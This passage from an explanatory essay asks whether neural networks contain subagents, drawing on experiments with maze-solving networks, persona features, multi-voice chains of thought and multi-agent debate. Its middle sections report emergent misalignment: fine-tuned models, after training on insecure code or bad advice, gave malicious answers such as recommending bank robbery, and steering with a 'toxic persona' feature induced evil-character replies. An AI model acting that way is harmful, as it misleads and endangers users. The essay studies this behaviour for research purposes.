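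This is a reasonable answer, much like Dennett's about committees of ever duller members, but it leaves open whether the cheese-seeking part is an agent. The mouse as a whole adapts its route to the walls of the maze, while the channels only mark a destination. The same computation might find the route to the cheese and the route to the corner, in which case the network would have one planner and two possible targets, like the smoker whose planning served her craving and her resolution equally well.

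The team also tried removing the signal by calculating how the network's activity changed when a maze contained cheese, then subtracting that change. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and carried on towards the corner. Silencing one subagent while the other keeps working would explain this, but so would a single agent that could no longer see the cheese.

A better experiment would damage the route-finding and leave the information intact. If one change made the mouse get lost on the way to cheese it could see but not on the way to the corner, and another change did the reverse, each destination would seem to have its own planner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* looks for shards in the same network, but offers its observations only as starting points for further work.

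A single evaluator that valued both places and gave too much weight to straight-line distance would lead the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so its choices don't require two agents either. Shard theory may still be right that rewards build up several influences, each active in different situations. But an influence needn't be an agent, and a shard that only adds to the value of some plans would be a module.

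### Directions that change a model's character

Language models are a more promising place to look for subagents, because they can produce characters who talk as if they had aims. Such a character, with its traits and manner of speaking, is called a persona. Users normally meet a helpful assistant, but the same model can write as other characters, such as a pirate or a poisoner.

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a high-dimensional space. Researchers often find that moving this position in a particular direction, which they call steering, changes one aspect of what the model writes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant to one end of such a direction. Some prompts are designed to push a model away from that end, and it can also drift away during certain ordinary conversations.

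The best evidence that personas have a causal role comes from an unexpected effect of training called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After learning to give incorrect advice on car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed inside, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into a small number of active features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and there were 2.1 million to choose from. They searched as follows:

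1. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts, and selected 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at most 10% of its answers incoherent.
3. They steered the misbehaving models in the opposite direction, which reduced their misbehaviour.

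The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was also active when users tried to get round a model's restrictions by telling it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model starts doing them too.

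When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the team's behavioural tests. So a component can change before anyone sees a difference in the model's behaviour.

### Villains in smaller models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the same idea on four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Another AI model judged between 17% and 35% of the answers to be misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice.

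They then steered the well-behaved models. In Google's Gemma 3, steering with a single feature linked to "evil" or "uncensored" characters made 62% of the answers misaligned, far more than any fine-tuning had. Most features had a much smaller effect, and only about a fifth of the candidates they had picked caused any emergent misalignment.

Pushing a network hard enough in any direction might disrupt it, so for comparison the team steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool, the features that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best steering strength, these random features produced misalignment in an average of 0.06% to 0.20% of answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features the team had selected by meaning. These averages are low, but the difference shows that the content of a feature matters.

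Steering misaligned versions of Gemma 2 by subtracting one feature reduced their misaligned answers to about 1%. But the features that were best at causing misbehaviour were not always good at stopping it. In two of the models, the strongest of these features failed to correct the misbehaviour across all three kinds of harmful advice, so no single feature seems to be responsible for every case.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an earlier experiment cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% by removing a single direction at every layer. Removing it at only one layer cut them to 4%. In the 2026 experiments, removing a small group of persona directions from the model's activity abolished the misbehaviour, but removing them from the changes that training made to its weights did not.

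The training procedure produced the new route to the behaviour after the old one was blocked, though this could look like a villain planning another way in. Training keeps adjusting the weights in whatever way reduces errors on the examples, so if it can't make one kind of change, it may arrive at the same behaviour through another.

### Is a persona an agent?

The features themselves don't meet the requirements for an agent. Steering adds the same list of numbers at every token, whatever the user has asked, and the list can't try something else if the user refuses to cooperate. In this respect it is like a drug that makes someone irritable. Experimenters can change the person's behaviour by varying the dose, but the person still decides what to say.

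Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found represent traits or styles, such as sarcasm and understatement. Different features also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. These results show that experimenters can alter parts of a model's character separately, as they can alter one person's moods, but not that each part wants something.

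Personas are a harder case. The feature for an evil character is only a direction, but the character the model produces can declare a wish to rule the world and propose cruel plans. If someone blocked its first plan for a task, it might well think of another. It could then meet the requirement that an agent change its means, but the whole model would be doing the planning. The assistant and the villain would be two ways for one system to behave, like the masks in Worley's account of the mind.

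Personas could compete only if at least two were active at the same time. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 towards its evil character, it sometimes added a disclaimer that its suggestions were only hypothetical. The disclaimer might have come from the assistant persona, but a single speaker with mixed tendencies might also add one, much as people who tell a cruel joke may add that they don't mean it.

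Fine-tuning GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused. One would expect this if the earlier training had shifted a disposition. But it isn't strong evidence against an agent, because even an agent determined to misbehave couldn't resist retraining that it didn't know about or couldn't influence.

All these experiments measured answers to questions, which show what a persona tends to say but not whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. A better test would give a steered model a harmful goal to pursue over many steps in a sealed simulation, and block each method it tried. If the model kept finding new methods, the experimenters could look for the computations that produced them, disable those computations, and check whether the ordinary assistant could still plan. If it couldn't, the two personas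 probably relied on the same planner.

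## Voices in the reasoning of language models

Two personas might be active at once when a language model argues with itself. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and the text often reads like a discussion, with a proposed method followed by an objection that it can't be right and then a compromise. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that this back-and-forth is a large part of why such models reason well. The title recalls Minsky's *Society of Mind*.

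### Three ways to read an argument with oneself

Suppose the student writes in her diary at six in the morning: "Time to get up. But I slept badly. Wait, the essay is due on Friday." There are at least three explanations:

1. She has found that writing down objections helps her think. The text resembles a conversation, but she isn't imagining anybody.
2. She imagines a strict tutor and a sympathetic friend, and writes what each would say. One mind is simulating two speakers.
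3. Her planner and her sleeper take turns with the pen, each trying to get what it wants.

Only the third reading treats subagents as literally real. The same three readings apply to a model's chain of thought, and Kim and colleagues don't argue for the third. They take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, and both involve simulation.

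### Counting the conversation

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave the same problems to ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each reasoning model, and told these to reason in writing too. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judge and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each text. The averages were:

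| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | QwQ-32B | Qwen-2.5-32B (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | 6.74 | 3.07 | 6.68 | 2.35 |
| Shift of perspective | 3.47 | 1.09 | 5.41 | 0.79 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.19 | 1.50 | 5.27 | 0.97 |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | 2.52 | 0.41 |

Reasoning models also write much more, and a longer text is likely to contain more of almost any behaviour, so the researchers compared models on the same problem and adjusted for length. DeepSeek-R1 was still more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show a behaviour more than once, by 34.5 percentage points for question-answering, 21.3 for shifts of perspective and 19.1 for reconciliation. The researchers did not list a significant difference for DeepSeek-R1 in conflict, the behaviour most typical of a debate, but they did list one for QwQ-32B, of 29.3 points.

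The judge also estimated how many distinct perspectives each text contained. Reasoning models averaged about 2.9 and the others 1.4, according to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a LessWrong commentary that read these figures off a chart. In DeepSeek-R1's text for one chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including one that recalled similar reactions and a sceptic that checked the others' assumptions. It found seven when DeepSeek-R1 had to reword a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire.

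To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the actual number (0.86). It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

This is a good test of whether the judge can find speakers who exist. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often the judge finds several speakers in the work of one person. A better test would include writing by one person, such as diaries, rough mathematical notes and philosophical dialogues. The judge ought to report several speakers in Plato's *Republic*, for example, and it would be right about the text even though one person wrote it.

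The judge also filled in a short personality questionnaire on behalf of each perspective. Perspectives in the reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in the chat models, and less in conscientiousness. This adds little, because the judge had already separated objections from proposals, and anyone rating the objections would find them less agreeable, whatever produced them.

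These counts all support the first reading. They are compatible with the other two, but a model that had only learned to write "wait" and "on the other hand" at useful moments would produce the same counts.

### Does the arguing help?

To test whether the conversation affects the answers, Kim and colleagues changed it by steering, the technique that other researchers used to bring out villainous personas. They used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and chose a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The task was the Countdown game, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

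Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours increased with the feature, and the model checked a result against the target about six more times per puzzle. Among other features chosen at random, those typical of conversation raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than the rest.

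An example from the study suggests that the doubling could come from patient trial and error, which one person could do alone. When asked to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77, the unsteered model used numbers it didn't have, such as 2.5, and gave a wrong answer. The steered model tried one combination after another, rejected each one that needed a number it lacked, and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). *A closer look* argues more generally that some unknown process inside the model might cause both the dialogue and the better reasoning, without either causing the other.

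Steering made the model activate about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise, even after an adjustment for length, as one would expect if the model were imagining a wider range of speakers. However, the labels were very broad. A language model had classed 15,436 of the 32,768 features, almost half, as related to expertise, and the expertise feature whose use increased most responds to numbers and arithmetic. A model that attempts more calculations will use that feature more, whether or not it is imagining other speakers.

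The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* says that the conversational behaviours and social roles together account for the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy, but the study's statistical breakdown attributes a little over 20% of the advantage to them. In that breakdown, each additional question and answer was associated with a 0.9 percentage point increase in accuracy, and each additional friendly remark, such as an agreement, with a 2 point increase. Each additional conflict or shift of perspective was associated with a 0.6 point decrease.

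The behaviours that predicted success were not the ones most like a clash between rivals. This counts against the idea that internal debate produces good answers, but it doesn't refute it, since a model may argue with itself more on attempts that are already going badly.

### Dialogue that nobody rewarded

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown puzzles. Nine tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer and the rest on the format, so the model was not rewarded for sounding like a conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 58%. Question-answering and conflict became more common throughout. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly increased.

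At step 40 the model worked through combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing remarks such as "Again no luck", and the judge found two personas, one methodical and one exploratory. The researchers take the model's use of "we" as a sign that the personas recognised themselves as a group. This is weak evidence, because people who write mathematics say "we" all the time, and the study's own examples of single-voice reasoning also use it.

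In a further experiment, the team first trained models on worked examples, then rewarded them for correct answers as before. Some models saw conversations between two, three or four characters, and others saw monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of training with rewards, the Qwen model trained on conversations got 38% of puzzles right, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. The two eventually reached similar accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, the model trained on conversations was still well ahead after 150 steps, getting 40% right compared with 18%.

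This is probably the best evidence that the form of the text matters, but the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of speakers. In one of the published conversations, the first character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers and the second corrects the mistake. The matching monologue goes straight to the answer. The models trained on conversations may therefore have learned how to recover from an error. Adding a third group, trained on monologues in which a single speaker makes and corrects the same mistakes, could separate the two explanations.

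These experiments make it likely that the conversational style, or something closely tied to it, helps the model reason, which counts against treating the style as decoration. They don't favour the second reading over the first, since phrases can be useful without an imagined speaker behind them. To look for such a speaker, researchers could search the network for a representation of who is speaking that reappears whenever "the sceptic" speaks. If they replaced it with the representation of a more trusting character, and the model then agreed instead of objecting, it would probably be simulating speakers.

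### Why the voices are poor candidates for subagents

The voices in a chain of thought have little opportunity to acquire goals or information of their own.

The same network, with the same weights, produces every sentence. Sharing weights doesn't rule out separate agents, because two copies of one chess program can play against each other. But the voices also share a context, which is all the text so far. When the network writes the "sceptic's" reply, it has access to everything the "proposer" has written, so one voice could hardly bluff the other. Price doubted that Plato's soul-parts were separate subjects because they lacked this kind of privacy.

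The voices also share a reward. In the Countdown training, a correct answer reinforced the whole text that led to it, including failed suggestions and mistaken objections. Unlike the networks in Dulberg's simulated animal, the methodical and exploratory voices had no separate rewards to make them diverge. If they have goals, the obvious one for both is getting the answer right.

A reasoning model could still contain subagents. Its network could have developed rival goal-directed parts during training, and these might influence what it writes. But there is no reason to expect one such part for each voice a reader notices in its reasoning.

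### Objections after the decision

Another problem is that the written reasoning may not describe the computation that produces the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested when three reasoning models settle on an answer. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and tracked how its answer and confidence changed from one sentence to the next.

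Confidence usually rose in one jump. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came when that model had written between 43% and 68% of its reasoning, depending on the set of problems. In Google's Gemma 4, it often came after only 13% to 23%. After the jump, the models still hedged, wrote "wait" and rechecked their work, but the answer hardly ever changed.

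Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model reached its original answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is a little unfair, since in the first case they also removed the later text, where the model might have caught the errors. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%, so the later text does have some effect on the answer.

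Earlier in the text, the models often really did settle on a different answer, with some confidence, and then abandon it. A chain of thought can therefore contain some objections that change the outcome and others that come too late to matter. The two kinds look alike in the text, and Kim and colleagues' judge would count them equally.

A sceptical objection that appears after the answer is fixed isn't part of any bargaining over it. Nobody knows how many of the conflicts in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning come that late, since Scalena and colleagues studied other models. Their method could settle this by cutting the text just before and just after each objection and checking whether the answer changes. Even a change would show only that the objection affected the answer, as a single person's second thoughts do.

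### Committees that really exist

Economists could check their test for several deciders on households of known size. Researchers can do the same with groups of language models.

In multi-agent debate, several models run separately. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each model first answers a question alone. In the next round, each reads all the answers and writes a new one, and after the last round a majority vote decides the final answer. The models form a literal committee, even if they are all copies of the same model. In the first round, each member has an answer that the others can't see. An operator can also stop one member without stopping the others, or give one a different goal.

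Several teams have used such committees to train a single model, a process called distillation. One version of the method in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trains a model on the debaters' responses that match the majority's final answer. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), the debate is between two teacher models that answer separately and then revise after reading each other's work, with the reminder "You don't have to agree".

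Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, compared three ways of doing this. Five copies of a model debated each problem for up to three rounds. The team kept reasoning that led to the right answer, especially cases where a copy corrected its own mistake after criticism. They then trained smaller models on the reasoning itself, on several different routes to the same answer, or with rewards for each good step.

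On average, the trained models did 4.8% better than before and only slightly worse than the debating group. The gains varied widely. With rewards for each step, Gemma-7B went from 51.1% to 63.1% on school mathematics problems, while Qwen3-8B went from 88.2% to 89.1%. Using 10 or 20 copies in the debates instead of five helped Qwen3-8B a little more but didn't help the smallest model, so nobody could work out the size of the group from the trained model's scores.

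Much of the improvement may not require a group. In one comparison on the school problems, a model that learned from its own attempts improved by 0.99%, and one that learned from the debates improved by 1.62%.

Accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell whether a committee produced an answer. A single model can perform almost as well as a group after learning from it, and sometimes without that training. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single models do better on questions with several steps when both are limited to the same number of thinking tokens. Tian and colleagues likewise note that debate generally does no better than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

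### Counting voices gives the wrong number

The style of the text is no better a guide. Luo and colleagues give an example about Cindy, who has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue eggs as green, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink, for a correct total of 27.

An ordinary single model reached 27, then wrote "Wait, but the answer is 24" and repeatedly checked and doubted its work. The five debaters all got 27 and confirmed one another's steps. The model trained on debates wrote four calm steps and the answer, in one voice. It sounded less like a committee than the ordinary model did, even though it had learned from one. This is a single example that the researchers chose to show off their method, but it is enough to show that the inference can fail.

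Counting speakers can also suggest too many agents. Kim and colleagues trained small models to write parts for up to four named characters, but only one network was running. A larger model had written all the characters' lines in the training examples, so those dialogues did not come from separate models talking to each other either.

All four combinations are possible:

| | The output has one voice | The output has several voices |
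|---|---|---|
| One model runs | A model trained on debates, solving the egg problem | A model trained to write conversations |
| Several models run | A debate in which a final judge prints only the answer | A debate with its full record |

DeepSeek-R1 belongs in the top right-hand corner. We know this from how it works, but someone who had only its text could easily put it in the bottom right.

Interventions work better. In a real debate, the members affect each other through messages, and an experimenter can block one message at a time while each member continues to work. Tian and colleagues do something like this when they let the members discard answers that look wrong before the next round, which generally improves the result. To explain why, they model the probability that a member answers correctly after reading N wrong answers as e^(−αN), where a larger α means that the member is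 easier to mislead. If α is 0.2, two wrong answers reduce the probability from 100% to 67%, and five reduce it to 37%.

To test whether the sceptical voice in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is a separate agent, researchers would have to disable the computation that writes the objections and see whether the model still came up with new approaches, then disable the computation that produces new approaches and see whether it still raised objections. Deleting the sceptic's sentences from the reasoning would not be the same test. A student's answer might change if somebody tore a page out of her notes, but that wouldn't mean the page had been a separate agent.

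Even if the two abilities proved separable, the sceptic might be only a module. It would look more like an agent if it kept finding new ways to delay an answer after the rest of the model had shown that the answer was correct.
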